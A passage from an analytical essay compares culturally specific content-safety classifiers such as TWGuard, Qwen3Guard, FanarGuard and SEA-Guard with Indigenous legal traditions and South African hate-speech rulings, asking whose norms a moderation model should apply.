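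Chu and colleagues at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom started with questions that users had put to a local chatbot and post titles from the gossip board of PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. At least two people labelled each selected item and discussed their disagreements. A language model with its safety training removed wrote further harmful examples, and the team kept 633 after human review. They retrained Meta's Llama Guard 3 on this data and called the result TWGuard.

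On 665 test prompts, the F1 score rose from 67.6 to 96.5, and the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. The old model had missed 43.6% of the harmful prompts. About 69% of these misses were phrased as casual gossip questions, a style common on the Taiwanese internet that can convey an insult or a threat. One prompt asked, in effect, how many years it would take for homosexuals to die out now that they can marry. Another used a vulgar Taiwanese Hokkien term for sex, written with Chinese characters chosen for their sound.

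Most of this improvement is in understanding the language. Meta's own policy would presumably forbid the remark about homosexuals dying out, but the old model failed to detect its hostility. TWGuard also keeps Llama Guard's categories of harm, so the gain, though real, is only weak evidence about differences in values.

The scores probably overstate TWGuard's performance too, because the test prompts came from the same pool as the training data, and Chu and colleagues had no independent Taiwanese dataset to test it on. They also used Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool to choose which items people would label, and took the safe examples from items those tools scored low. A Taiwanese insult that both American tools missed could therefore have entered the training data as safe without any Taiwanese person reviewing it.

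### Local news as a teacher

News reports are another source of local knowledge. In *Enhancing Content Moderation with Culturally-Aware Models*, Chan, Redondo García and colleagues (2023) trained separate language models on recent articles from popular outlets in ten places, including Nigeria, India, Hong Kong and the United States. They then used past decisions by the platform's moderators to train each model to detect and explain rule violations in podcasts.

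In one Australian podcast, a speaker attacked the Voice, a proposal to give Indigenous Australians representation under the constitution. Local moderators marked the passage as worth watching, but not as a violation. The model trained on Australian news gave it a 0.448 probability of being a violation, while the American model gave it 0.129. The Australian model's score better reflected the local moderators' concern.

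The broader results are mixed. The American and British models did best on podcasts from their own countries, but the American model beat the Canadian one on Canadian podcasts, and no model was clearly best on Australian ones. Every model trained on news from any country did better than one that was not, so some of the benefit may have come from extra and more recent text. All four test countries are English-speaking and Western, because the team had too few labelled violations from anywhere else. Ten human raters mostly preferred explanations from their own country's model, but their agreement was not statistically significant.

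News is also biased, because it reflects what editors choose to print and, in some countries, what the government lets them print. A model that uses it may learn how local people talk about a subject without learning what they consider harmful. In this system, the platform's global rules still determined what counted as harmful.

### Chinese law and Qwen3Guard

None of these classifiers takes its standard from a statute. China has gone furthest in writing state requirements that a builder can turn directly into labels and tests. Its national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports the registration and testing of services that can shape public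 opinion or mobilise people.

The standard lists 31 types of safety risk. Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must then filter all training data, and the standard suggests using keywords, classifiers and manual checks. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document whose list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power.

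The rules for annotators are unusually detailed. Companies must train them in the relevant laws and test them before they start work. Different people must do the labelling and the reviewing, and at least one reviewer must approve each safety label. Google published nothing comparable about the people who labelled comments for Perspective.

The standard also prohibits excessive caution. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". A user whose harmless question is refused could cite this sentence, but it might not help much, because "unhealthy" is vague and companies know the consequences of allowing too much. The standard's translators at Georgetown University think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter provisions in such a competitive industry.

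Chinese companies helped write the rules that bind them. The drafters include Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. State law and company policy are therefore less distinct as sources of values than their names suggest.

Alibaba helped draft the standard and also makes Qwen3Guard, but this does not prove that the standard shaped the classifier. Qwen3Guard does not simply reproduce the standard. Qwen lists nine categories for it, which are too coarse to show whether a model meets a standard with 31. When Qwen3Guard checks a chatbot's answer, it also reports whether the chatbot refused, which would help a company measure excessive caution.

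Qwen3Guard seems to apply a political threshold that fits some Mandarin-speaking places better than others. In strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, it wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts in the Taiwanese test, 18 of which concerned politics. One asked a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and make a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine and its implications for Taiwan. The Taiwanese annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion, so by their standard the flag was a false positive, though a censor in Beijing might call it correct. The loose mode made about a third as many such errors but had a lower F1 score. An operator in Taipei could also ignore the political category, if someone there knew to do so.

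This matters outside the Chinese-speaking world because Qwen3Guard is free and widely useful. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, uses it as one of its tools, so a Chinese company's categories can affect whether an Arabic model counts as safe.

### Whether the models supply the norms

The main objection to classifiers like FanarGuard and SEA-Guard is that their "local" norms come largely from language models. The models acting as judges received only general instructions. FanarGuard's were told to look for values such as respect for Islam, modesty and family honour, and SEA-Guard's to apply a short definition of harm together with "cultural knowledge". Neither set of instructions included a ruling on frog meat or a description of Songkran, so the models had to fill in such details from their training data. Fatehkia and colleagues themselves say that this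 data is largely English and carries Western biases.

The same criticism applies to Tasawong and colleagues. They declined to build on Qwen3Guard or ShieldGemma because the safety policies behind those classifiers are opaque and could introduce unknown biases, but they used general models with similarly opaque policies to generate and label their data.

The builders' human checks allow a partial test of the objection.

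| Classifier | Who wrote the cultural examples | Who labelled them | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard | Language models | Four language models | 1,448 separate test answers |
| SEA-Guard | Language models | One language model, ten times | 100 items for each of 32 reviewers |
| CultureGuard | A model, from English originals | A panel of language models | A small subset |
| TWGuard | Taiwanese users, and a model for 633 items | People, for every harmful item | The labels themselves |

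The native speakers accepted about 92% of SEA-Guard's labels, and FanarGuard's scores correlate moderately with those of Egyptian and Sudanese raters. These results refute the strongest version of the objection, that a language model has learned nothing about local norms and only applies American ones.

The choice of model strongly affected what counted as an Arab norm. The judges' correlations with the human raters ranged from 0.21 for Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, to 0.52 for Qwen2.5-72B. Yet on the training data, the panel of judges had a reliability of 0.85 for cultural ratings, which the team read as high agreement. These figures come from different data and slightly different calculations, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models' ratings of a culture can match one another while matching the ratings of people who belong to it much less.

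Human checks of this kind also cannot find omissions. A Thai reviewer who sees 100 finished items can mark a wrong label, but has no occasion to mention an offence that no model generated. Real complaints and real posts are the best remedy so far, and FanarGuard and TWGuard both rightly start with them. Complaints miss some problems too, because they come from people who were offended and took the trouble to report it. Users who found Fanar's answers too conservative may not have thought of that as a breach of Arab norms.

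Newer models will probably know more about local customs than the ones that judged FanarGuard's data, so they will make fewer plain mistakes. But people in Khartoum or Manila will have a say in the standard only if they write down the norms, or label the difficult cases, before a model extends their answers to more examples.

### "Arab" and "Southeast Asian" as single views

Fatehkia and colleagues chose not to model differences among Arab communities because they wanted to capture the points on which Arab and Western views differ most. A single standard is reasonable for some of these points. For example, an insult to the Prophet Muhammad would offend most people from Morocco to Oman.

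The topic list contains much harder cases, such as polygamy, which Tunisia has banned since 1956 but Qatar allows. An answer that calls polygamy unjust would agree with Tunisian law but could still get a low score for cultural alignment. Even frog meat is less simple than it seems, since the Maliki school of Islamic law, which predominates in much of North Africa, generally permits it. Two of the three raters live in Egypt and one in Sudan, so none lives in the Maghreb or in the Gulf, where FanarGuard was built.

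Reformers stand to lose most. The instruction for producing misaligned answers was to express personal autonomy, freedom of expression and gender equality as Western values. The judges scored each answer afterwards, so the classifier did not automatically learn that equality is offensive. Still, an Egyptian feminist who argues for equal inheritance would sound much more like the "Western" examples than the "Arab" ones. The classifier may treat her as a foreigner, even though she belongs to the culture as much as her opponents do.

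SEA-Guard handles national differences better because each training item has a country attached. The SEA-Guard paper gives a prompt that assumes every Indonesian is Muslim as an example of cultural harm. But when a user writes in English and mentions no country, the classifier has little information about which country's norms apply. This matters for LGBTQ+ issues, one of the 53 topics. Thailand has recognised same-sex marriage since January 2025, while Malaysia punishes gay sex, so an answer about a same-sex wedding could be ordinary in Thailand and sensitive in Malaysia.

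Differences within a country get less attention. The characters who asked SEA-Guard's questions ranged from children to pensioners. The instructions for judging answers mentioned offence to "certain cultural/religious/social groups", but did not specify which groups or what to do when groups in one country disagree. Each item received a single label, which does not record who would object. In Shafiq's family in Bangladesh, grandmother and grandson disagreed about remarks on skin colour, and a national average would misrepresent at least one of them.

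Cost is no longer a good reason for such broad groupings. A version of TWGuard trained on only 1,078 examples, none of them synthetic, still reached an F1 score of 95.6, although it flagged more safe prompts than the full version. The score may be lower on new data, but a few people could label that many examples in weeks, so Tunis and Doha could each afford their own classifier.

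## The case for Indigenous law

Even if every country had its own classifier, peoples whose law is older than their state would still live under someone else's rules. Most national law in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States came with settlers, and the courts there were slow to treat Indigenous rules as law. John Borrows, an Anishinaabe legal scholar, remembers a Canadian chief justice telling him, "You say Indigenous law exists; I don't believe it for a minute." In *Practical Engagement with Indigenous Legal Traditions*, Friedland repeats the story and accepts that these laws are largely invisible outside the communities that live by them.

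In 2022 New Zealand's Supreme Court agreed unanimously that tikanga, or Māori law and custom, has a place in the country's common law wherever it is relevant. The court left lower courts to work out how to apply it, according to RNZ's *Can the courts measure mana?* The Law Commission's *He Poutama* (2023), an official study of tikanga, reports that judges have called tikanga the "first law" of New Zealand and a "free-standing legal framework". In the United States, many tribal nations run their own courts.

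Indigenous law is more than a set of values, which matters for a classifier. An annotator who knew only that a community valued respect and harmony would have little idea which posts to flag. A legal tradition also has ways of deciding what respect requires in a particular dispute and what should happen to someone who fails to show it.

### Borrows's five sources

Borrows identifies five sources of Indigenous law in *Canada's Indigenous Constitution* (2010). Sacred law comes from creation stories, ceremonies and other teachings about the Creator. Natural law comes from watching the land and its animals, and learning what happens when people mistreat them. Deliberative law comes from discussion and persuasion, for example in a council. Positivistic law consists of rules that someone with authority proclaims. Customary law, which outsiders often assume is all of Indigenous law, consists of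 practices that people have come to regard as binding.

A single rule can have several of these sources. The Navajo Nation's written code (2010) includes a bill of rights and notes on court decisions. In a 1988 case about the seizure of a car, the Navajo Supreme Court held that the right to a fair hearing did not come from American statutes. Navajos already had a custom of notifying everyone involved in a dispute and letting them, along with other interested people, defend their positions. A platform that followed this custom would have told Hamid why it objected to his joke about the end of exams, then listened to him, and probably to the friend he was answering, before removing anything.

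The legal scholar Aimée Craft explains that Anishinaabe law comes largely from nature and the spirit of particular territories, according to a summary by CRIDAQ (2021), a research centre in Quebec. This is partly why Anishinaabe people hesitate to apply their law elsewhere. A company that enforced an Anishinaabe rule worldwide would therefore go against the tradition it meant to respect. A forum that an Anishinaabe community runs for itself would be a more sensible place to start, although it would still be unclear whether the law applied to members who post from Toronto.

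### Reading stories as cases

Much of this law is in stories, and outsiders can miss it. In *An Inside Job*, Napoleon and Friedland (2016) describe a non-Indigenous school principal in a Cree community in northern Alberta. Three elders each told a story at a school board meeting. The principal thanked them and began to move on to the next item, until a board member explained that the elders had made serious complaints about the principal's behaviour. A classifier given a transcript of the meeting might well miss the complaints too.

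Val Napoleon and Hadley Friedland, legal scholars in Canada, teach people to read Indigenous stories as law students read judgments. Their work builds on *First Nations Law (in Canada)* (Borrows, 1996), which sets out a tale about the trickster Nanabush as a case with facts, an issue and a resolution. *Gathering the Threads* (Friedland and Napoleon, 2015) extends the approach from one story to many. The researcher starts with a specific question, such as how a people responds to harm within the group, and then writes a brief of each relevant story under five headings.

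The table applies this to a story that Angela Sidney, a Tagish elder from the Yukon, told about a boy called Moldy Head. The right-hand column is only an illustration, and a Tagish reader might fill it in differently.

| Heading | What the reader looks for | Moldy Head |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The main human problem, as a question | How should people treat the fish they depend on? |
| Facts | Whatever matters to that issue | A boy falls into the water. Fish save him and take him to the ocean, where they seem to him to be people |
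| Decision | What resolves the problem | He returns home and teaches his people how to behave towards fish |
| Reason | The stated or implied reason | Fish deserve the kind of respect that people do (inferred) |
| Bracket | What the reader can't explain and sets aside for now | How a boy could live among fish |

Sidney drew a lesson about speech from the story: "That's why kids are told not to insult fish." No category in the MLCommons list of hazards covers insulting an animal.

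One story is not enough to establish a rule, though. Friedland and Napoleon's main project, which ran from 2012 to 2014, covered six legal traditions. Each student researcher analysed 20 to 40 stories. The students then combined their results into an account of who may decide a matter and by what steps, how people should respond to harm, what they owe one another and what they can expect in return. They had to cite a source for each principle so that others could dispute it. They also tried to interview elders in groups, because Friedland and Napoleon did not want any one elder to have the final word.

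Parts of these accounts remained empty. Friedland and Napoleon think colonialism may have destroyed some rules, while others may be so familiar that nobody thinks to explain them. Anyone who asks a community for a list of harmful speech could therefore get an answer that leaves out the most basic rule.

At a three-day workshop in Fort St. John, British Columbia, in 2011, community members, academics and other professionals used the method on ten Cree and ten Dene stories. They reconsidered the resulting principles from the viewpoint of the women in the stories, then made up new stories that applied the principles to present-day problems. Napoleon and Friedland, who were not neutral observers, report overwhelmingly positive feedback but describe the legal results as a very small start. The workshop suggests that people can learn the method quickly. It did not test whether two groups working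 separately would draw the same principles from the same stories, which a classifier's builder would also want to know.

### An insult under Mead's five tests

*The Intertwining of Tikanga into Aotearoa's Common Law* quotes the Māori scholar Sir Hirini Moko Mead calling tikanga the Māori "common law". His book *Tikanga Māori* ends with five tests for new matters, such as genetic engineering, on which tradition has no settled view. Mead stresses that the tests produce a position, not the definitive one, since different communities may assess the same matter differently.

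The tests can be applied to a real comment. The Spinoff's *Why social media is not a safe place for indigenous people* (2019) reports that a man with a fake profile picture suggested roasting Lizzie Marvelly, a Māori musician and commentator, on a spit, and compared her flesh to bacon. The analysis below is only an illustration, because a ruling would have to come from people with authority in tikanga.

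1. **Tapu** is the sacred or restricted state of people, places and things. Māori traditionally use cooked food to remove tapu, so describing a person as food attacks her tapu directly, and people once treated such remarks as grave curses. The comment probably breaches tapu.
2. **Mauri** is life force, and Mead describes this test as essentially one of risks to life. A single comment is unlikely to endanger Marvelly, but hundreds of them might seriously harm her wellbeing. The text of one comment gives no indication of how many others she received.
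3. **Take-utu-ea** applies when there seems to be a breach of tapu or mauri. The *take* is the breach, the *utu* is a response that both sides accept, and *ea* is the state they reach when the matter is settled. Deleting the comment would limit the damage but would hardly settle anything. An apology might, if anyone could find out who the man was.
4. **Precedent** means looking for guidance in earlier events and traditional stories. Māori oral history includes quarrels that began when someone likened a chief to food. An expert would know which of them was relevant and how it ended.
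5. **Principles** can help where the other tests do not. They include *manaakitanga* (care and hospitality), *mana* (standing or authority) and *whanaungatanga* (kinship and its obligations). The comment shows no care for Marvelly and tries to lower her mana. The Spinoff also cites Graham Cameron's argument that racist speech damages relationships, so limiting it is less a matter of censorship than of upholding whanaungatanga.

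Most safety classifiers would presumably flag this comment as harassment, so the tests lead to the same label for different reasons. They affect the remedy, because removing the comment does not complete the third test. They could also change the label in other cases. A cheerful joke about boiling an elder's head for dinner might get a low toxicity score, but many Māori would recognise it as an old and serious curse.

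The comment about Marvelly was an attack when it appeared on Facebook. The Spinoff then printed it in full in a Māori columnist's article to show readers the abuse Māori face online. A classifier that received only the words would have to give both uses the same score.

### Harms missing from standard lists

In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid the name, image and voice of someone who has died, often until the mourning ends. How long this lasts and the exact rules differ between communities. Australian broadcasters commonly show a warning before programmes that may include such material. After the Yolngu singer Gurrumul died in 2017, news outlets called him Dr G. Yunupingu, and his family later agreed to public use of his name again. The same article naming him could therefore have been welcome before his death, distressing during the mourning and acceptable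 once his family had agreed.

Tikanga also recognises harm to the dead. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision concerned Peter Ellis, a New Zealander who died while appealing against convictions for sexually abusing children. Some of the judges took into account that under tikanga a person's mana survives death, so Ellis, who was not Māori, still had an interest in clearing his name. In English law and the systems based on it, relatives generally cannot sue for defamation of the dead.

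Secret and sacred knowledge fits the usual categories even less well. In 1976 a group of Pitjantjatjara men asked a court in Australia's Northern Territory to stop the sale of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. Decades earlier, men had told him in confidence about sites and objects of deep religious significance. The group feared serious damage to their community if women, children and uninitiated men learned the book's contents. The court stopped its sale in the territory. A classifier would probably label the text a harmless description of a landscape, because the harm depends on who reads it.

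Other harms look ordinary because they depend on what a person has experienced before. The Conversation's *97% of Indigenous people report seeing negative social media content weekly* describes research at Macquarie University, supported by Facebook Australia, on what Indigenous people encounter online. Besides white supremacist content, participants reported challenges to their identity and conflicts within their own communities. "You don't look Aboriginal" contains no slur, and someone might mean it as a neutral remark, but to a person who has heard it many times, it can deny who they are.

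A classifier could handle some of these cases if it knew the date, the audience, the community concerned and whether the right person had given permission. It would also need answers other than "safe" and "unsafe", such as "ask the family" or "show only to members". A policy-reading classifier could probably do this, but the platform would have to supply the facts. Collecting them is also risky, because the company would then have a record of every user's clan, gender and ceremonial status, which many people would not want it to have.

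No deployed content-safety classifier based on Indigenous law has come to light, though a community could be running one without publicising it. *Tikanga in technology* (Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson, 2025) describes the closest example, a digital library whose software can set access rights by membership of an iwi (tribe), a hapū (subtribe) or a whānau (extended family). One person can belong to several of these groups. The software does not judge whether speech is harmful, but unlike an ordinary safety classifier, it can take account of who is asking for access.

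The library's wider project also let a community control access in stages. The leaders of Te Rau Aroha, a marae (communal meeting place), held back when technologists wanted to scan their meeting house. They first gave the team one local story, about the navigator Tama Rereti, to see whether the team would understand and look after it. Access to the meeting house and its stories about genealogy depended on the result.

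### Rules for comments and a proposed law in New Zealand

Whakaata Māori, New Zealand's Māori broadcaster, bases rules for its social media pages partly on tikanga. Its *Community Guidelines* compare the pages to a marae, where customs protect everyone present. The broadcaster asks people to consider, before they post, whether their contribution is *tika* (fair, accurate and balanced) and *pono* (authentic and honest), whether it shows *aroha* (respect, generosity and care for others), and whether it comes from a *ngākau Māori*, literally a Māori heart, which the English version explains as "including our intrinsic Māori values".

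The broadcaster's list of what it may remove is much more conventional. It includes violent, obscene, racist, sexist and homophobic comments, as well as advertisements, nudity, cruelty to animals and repetitive posts. A classifier could easily apply most of this list. The four questions are harder to apply, partly because they can conflict, as when a comment is honest but unkind. The guidelines do not specify how the questions should affect removal decisions. For now, Whakaata Māori itself monitors the page during working hours on weekdays.

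The four questions may be more useful before a comment appears than afterwards. Whakaata Māori puts them to the writer, who knows what they meant and whom they are addressing. A classifier could likewise show the questions to anyone about to post a borderline comment. The program would then not have to decide what a Māori heart is, and the writer could reconsider before posting.

New Zealand's government was vaguer in its 2023 proposal for regulating online platforms, *Safer Online Services and Media Platforms*. It suggested that a new regulator could use "tikanga processes", but InternetNZ's *Māori*, a commentary from the non-profit that manages the .nz domain, notes that the proposal did not define them. Māori would have helped govern the regulator and write its codes, but the platforms would have had no obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and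 the British Crown. Unless the codes required it, a company could have complied without considering tikanga.

Leaving tikanga undefined may have been sensible, since officials who define it take that decision away from Māori. But a platform could not follow such a process, let alone build a classifier around it, until someone defined the term. InternetNZ wanted Māori to share in designing and governing the new rules, which would have been better than leaving the term undefined.

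### Whether codification distorts the law

Writing Indigenous law into a policy can change the law. Colonial officials in parts of Africa recorded local custom largely as senior men described it, and rules that people had once argued over became fixed. In research for its tikanga study, the Law Commission sets out universal principles that vary in application, depend on context and can be implicit. A written policy would have to make at least some of them explicit.

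Translation creates further problems. According to RNZ, *mana* can mean power, authority, prestige or effectiveness. An annotator told to remove "attacks on authority" might remove ordinary political criticism, which protecting mana hardly requires. *Indigenous Legal Research Methodology as Legal Practice* (2020) discusses the interpretation and translation involved in writing case briefs of stories, and considers other ways of learning law, including from the land.

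Friedland and Napoleon answer that "law is not fruit". Nobody can pick and preserve it, because people remake all law whenever they use it. They point to *Delgamuukw*, a Canadian land rights case that one legal digest lists under 31 subjects. Lawyers who cite it on court procedure do not worry that this will stop others from citing it on land title. Similarly, a story can support a principle about harmful speech and later support one about fishing. Friedland and Napoleon also regard the idea that Indigenous law is too fragile to use this way as colonial. If people cannot use their own law in a crisis, they will turn to the state's.

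Experts make a similar reply to the charge that tikanga is too unpredictable for courts. They say judges can establish it through precedent, evidence and expert testimony, according to *Tikanga and Aotearoa New Zealand law, āke āke āke?* by the New Zealand law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts. Indigenous governments also write laws. In 1980 the Navajo Nation's council added sex equality to its bill of rights and explained that this was in keeping with Navajo tradition. Weakening the bill now requires a vote of the Navajo people.

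Some Māori concepts have even been the basis for scores. The engineer Kēpa Morgan's Mauri Model, which he developed to assess water quality, rates a project's effect on mauri from −2 to +2 in four areas. In one application, participants gave a weight of 40% to the ecosystem, 30% to the hapū, 20% to the wider community and 10% to the whānau. Suppose a project does some harm to the ecosystem, does not affect the hapū, helps the community a little and helps the whānau a lot. Its total is

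0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.

The people affected set the weights, which is better than having a developer guess them. But a total of zero hides the damage to the ecosystem, just as a majority vote among annotators hides the minority's views. People using the model can examine and dispute the four ratings, which they couldn't do if a classifier reported only the total.

Written Indigenous law can also include much that comes from other legal systems. In *The Three Lives of Mamengwaa*, Fletcher (2025), a law professor and tribal judge, explains that American tribal codes borrow extensively from state and federal law because that is easiest. Tribal judges then have to enforce rules that fit their communities badly. Fletcher finds that these courts are using customary law more often, but still rarely. He wants judges to look for custom when a rule came from outside or conflicts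 with the nation's own ideas about relationships. A classifier's builders could likewise ask the community about each category in a borrowed list of harms before keeping it.

These replies show that Indigenous peoples can write down and use their law without destroying it, but they are less convincing as a defence of classifiers. Friedland and Napoleon trust written principles because people keep interpreting them together and can trace each one to its source. A classifier trained on fixed labels applies one interpretation thousands of times a day, with no chance for people to discuss it. A classifier that reads a written policy would be an improvement if the community wrote the policy, attached a source to each rule and decided the doubtful cases itself.

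Secret knowledge would remain a problem even then. A developer would need examples to train a classifier to recognise it, and collecting them could itself be a disclosure that the law forbids. A community could instead keep its own register of restricted material and compare posts with it on its own computers, but it would need to control its data. The platform would then have to accept the community's answer without seeing the register.

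## Ubuntu and one song in the South African courts

South African judges have drawn on ubuntu, an African moral idea, since white minority rule ended in 1994. In 2011 one judge cited it in ruling that a liberation song was hate speech. Later judges considered the same song, sung by the same person, and ruled that it was not hate speech, without relying on ubuntu. The judgments give little evidence that ubuntu explains the different outcomes.

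Ubuntu means roughly "humanness" in Zulu and related languages. People often explain it with the proverb "A person is a person through other persons", but the proverb alone gives little idea of which acts are wrong. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz tried to supply a principle in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007) and in later papers. On Metz's account, an act is right if it respects harmony between people and wrong if it promotes discord. Harmony has two parts. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and work towards shared goals, and they show solidarity when they help one another out of sympathy. Discord consists of division into "us" and "them", and ill will.

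A crowd singing about shooting an enemy is an awkward case for this theory. The singers feel united, but they also set themselves against the people in the song. Metz allows hostility towards hostile people if it is necessary to stop them. The song could therefore have been right under apartheid but wrong once the injustice had ended. South Africans disagree about whether it has ended, and an annotator could not determine this from the lyrics.

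### Twelve features of ubuntu

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned ubuntu. The final constitution does not, but judges kept using the idea. In the 2011 case *Malema and 'shoot the boer'*, Judge Lamont condensed earlier judgments into twelve features of ubuntu. The table lists them in his order. The grouping in the right-hand column is an interpretation, since Lamont did not sort them.

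| | Feature | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrasts with vengeance | Remedy |
| 2 | Places a high value on human life | Wrongfulness |
| 3 | Values dignity, compassion and respect for others' humanity | Wrongfulness |
| 4 | Prefers mediation to confrontation | Remedy |
| 5 | Requires good attitudes and shared concern | Wrongfulness |
| 6 | Restores harmony and the victim's dignity without ruining the wrongdoer | Remedy |
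| 7 | Prefers restorative to retributive justice | Remedy |
| 8 | Prefers reconciliation to estrangement | Remedy |
| 9 | Helps wrongdoers see the hurt they caused and change | Remedy |
| 10 | Prefers mutual understanding to punishment | Remedy |
| 11 | Favours face-to-face meetings | Remedy |
| 12 | Favours civil dialogue based on mutual tolerance | Both |

Eight of the twelve concern only what should happen after a wrong. In one case Lamont cites, a 2006 defamation suit, two Constitutional Court judges argued that an apology could repair more than a large award of damages could.

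The features of ubuntu that bear on wrongfulness are its least distinctive, because human rights law and most religions also value life and dignity. A developer who asked annotators to mark posts "harmful" or "harmless" in the spirit of ubuntu would be relying on these shared values. The twelfth feature could support either side in a dispute over speech, because it includes both civility, a reason to object to an insulting song, and tolerance, a reason not to ban it.

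### The 2011 ruling and the 2012 agreement

In March 2010 Julius Malema, then president of the youth league of the governing African National Congress (ANC), sang "Dubul' ibhunu" at four events. The title means "shoot the Boer", but many people know the song as "Kill the Boer". *Boer* is Afrikaans for "farmer" and also refers to Afrikaners, the white Afrikaans-speaking people whose leaders ran the apartheid state. AfriForum, a group that campaigns mainly for Afrikaners' rights, took Malema to the Equality Court. Malema and the ANC replied that "the Boer" stood for the apartheid regime.

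Lamont accepted that this had been the song's main meaning during the struggle against apartheid. For years nobody had complained about it, and one recording sounded like a lullaby. Then newspapers translated the words. Malema kept singing them while making a gun shape with his hand, knowing how Afrikaners would now understand them.

At the time, the Equality Act banned words about a group that could reasonably be taken to show a clear intention to hurt, to harm or incite harm, or to promote hatred. The speaker's real intention did not matter. Lamont held that if different groups reasonably understood the words differently, each meaning counted, so it was enough that Afrikaners could reasonably hear the song as a call to shoot them.

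Judge Lamont invoked ubuntu when he rejected the argument that the song was heritage. He reasoned that since apartheid ended, the enemy had become "the friend, the brother", and people had to foster this new relationship in the spirit of ubuntu. But the Act already ruled out fairness as a defence to hate speech, so ubuntu gave a moral reason for a result that Lamont read the Act as requiring anyway.

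The remedy left more room for ubuntu, but Lamont made surprisingly little use of it there. The Act allowed the court to order an apology, damages or regular progress reports. Lamont instead banned Malema and the ANC from singing the song at any meeting, public or private, and told everyone else that both law and ubuntu obliged them to comply. The trial itself was closer to the twelve features than the remedy was. Lamont allowed a live broadcast and admitted evidence that courts normally exclude, so that the parties could "scratch the wound open" and look for a solution.

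The parties settled on appeal, after the president of the Supreme Court of Appeal suggested mediation. On 1 November 2012 the court made their agreement an order. According to Molahlehi (2022), the judgment in the next round of the dispute, the parties recognised every community's right to celebrate its heritage and accepted that some words in struggle songs may hurt minorities. Malema and the ANC promised to encourage their supporters to show restraint and dropped their appeal, and AfriForum gave up the order it had won.

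The published terms do not mention ubuntu, but they fit its remedial features far better than the ban did. They also left open whether the song was hate speech. By the end of 2016 Malema was singing it again, now as leader of a new party, the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), which wants the state to take land without compensation. AfriForum regarded this as a breach of the agreement. Malema disputed that, and the promise had been only to encourage restraint, which is vaguer than a promise to stop.

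### The opposite answer in 2022 and 2024

AfriForum complained again in December 2020, seeking an apology, a ban and a payment of R500,000 to an organisation that fights racial hatred. Molahlehi dismissed the complaint in August 2022, in the same Equality Court where Lamont had sat.

One reason was a change in the statute. *Amaning and Others v Ackerman* (2024), a judgment about a racist slur, sets out the old section and explains that the Constitutional Court struck out the word "hurtful" in July 2021. Speech now falls under the section only if a reasonable person could read it as showing a clear intention to harm or incite harm *and* to promote hatred. Molahlehi concluded that the 2011 ruling, which had relied on hurt, was no longer binding. The change in the statute can't fully explain the reversal, because Lamont had also found incitement to harm and promotion of hatred.

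The judges also understood the song differently. AfriForum's main witness, Ernst Roets, said it contributed to attacks on farms, but under cross-examination he could name only one murder whose perpetrator had cited the song. The EFF called Liz Gunner, a scholar of African song, who described a long tradition of making political arguments in song. In another EFF song, Malema wields a stick and a beating is coming. Gunner explained that the beating meant a political defeat for President Jacob Zuma's government, not an assault. Molahlehi accepted this approach and read "Dubul' ibhunu" as a demand for land and economic change.

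The Supreme Court of Appeal agreed in *AfriForum v Economic Freedom Fighters and Others* (2024). By then AfriForum's lawyer had conceded that other people could lawfully sing the song in other circumstances, so the court considered only the occasions in the complaint. It asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" would understand, taking account of the speaker, the context and the likelihood of harm, much as the Rabat factors do. Such a person would know the song's history, the EFF's policies and that protest singers do not mean their words literally. The court contrasted the song with a T-shirt that read "kill all whites", which had no context to soften it.

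This reasoning is persuasive for a political party's birthday celebration. It is weaker for the town of Senekal, where Malema led the song in October 2020 during a tense protest over the murder of a young farm manager. The court dealt with this occasion in one paragraph and saw no reason to treat it differently. But the murder had just brought rival groups, AfriForum and the EFF, onto the street, and that seems like relevant context.

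On 27 March 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal (Qodashe, 2025, *ConCourt dismisses AfriForum's application for leave to appeal 'Kill the boer' ruling*). It found no reasonable prospects of success, and the Daily Friend, a South African opinion site, complained that it gave no other reasons. The ruling that now stands covers particular performances and rests on the view that a reasonable listener would not hear a call for murder in them, so AfriForum went too far when it accused the court of legalising calls for the murder of Afrikaners and farmers.

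The courts therefore based the later rulings mainly on context and partly on the amended statute. They did not visibly rely on ubuntu, but they did draw on African culture through Gunner's evidence about political song. A developer building a classifier on "African norms" would still have to choose between ubuntu, which supported the Afrikaners seeking to ban the song in 2011, and the tradition of political song, which supported the singer in 2022.

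### A speech and a slur

A separate ruling in August 2025 went against Malema over a speech. In October 2022 he asked party members why they had not followed up on a white man involved in a clash at a school protest, and told them, "You must never be scared to kill." Judge Mark Sher found that this incited extreme harm on the grounds of race, according to the Daily Maverick opinion article *High court finding against Malema shines spotlight on inexplicable omission by ConCourt*. The EFF said it would appeal. The ruling is compatible with the one on the song, because Malema was using plain speech about someone listeners might be able to find.

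South African courts give context much less weight for some words. In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld a hate speech finding against Willem Ackerman, a businessman who had repeatedly used the k-word, a slur for Black people, in conversations with another white man. allAfrica's *Private Conversation Is No Shield for Racist Language Such As the K-Word* (2026) reports the court's view that the word is hateful whatever the circumstances of the conversation. A classifier could reasonably start with a strong presumption against the k-word, except in quotation, and no presumption about the song.

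### What a classifier could return

A classifier that receives only the lyrics and flags "Dubul' ibhunu" matches the 2011 judgment but produces false positives under the 2024 one. Training it on both judgments would not help unless each example also included the occasion and the version of the law.

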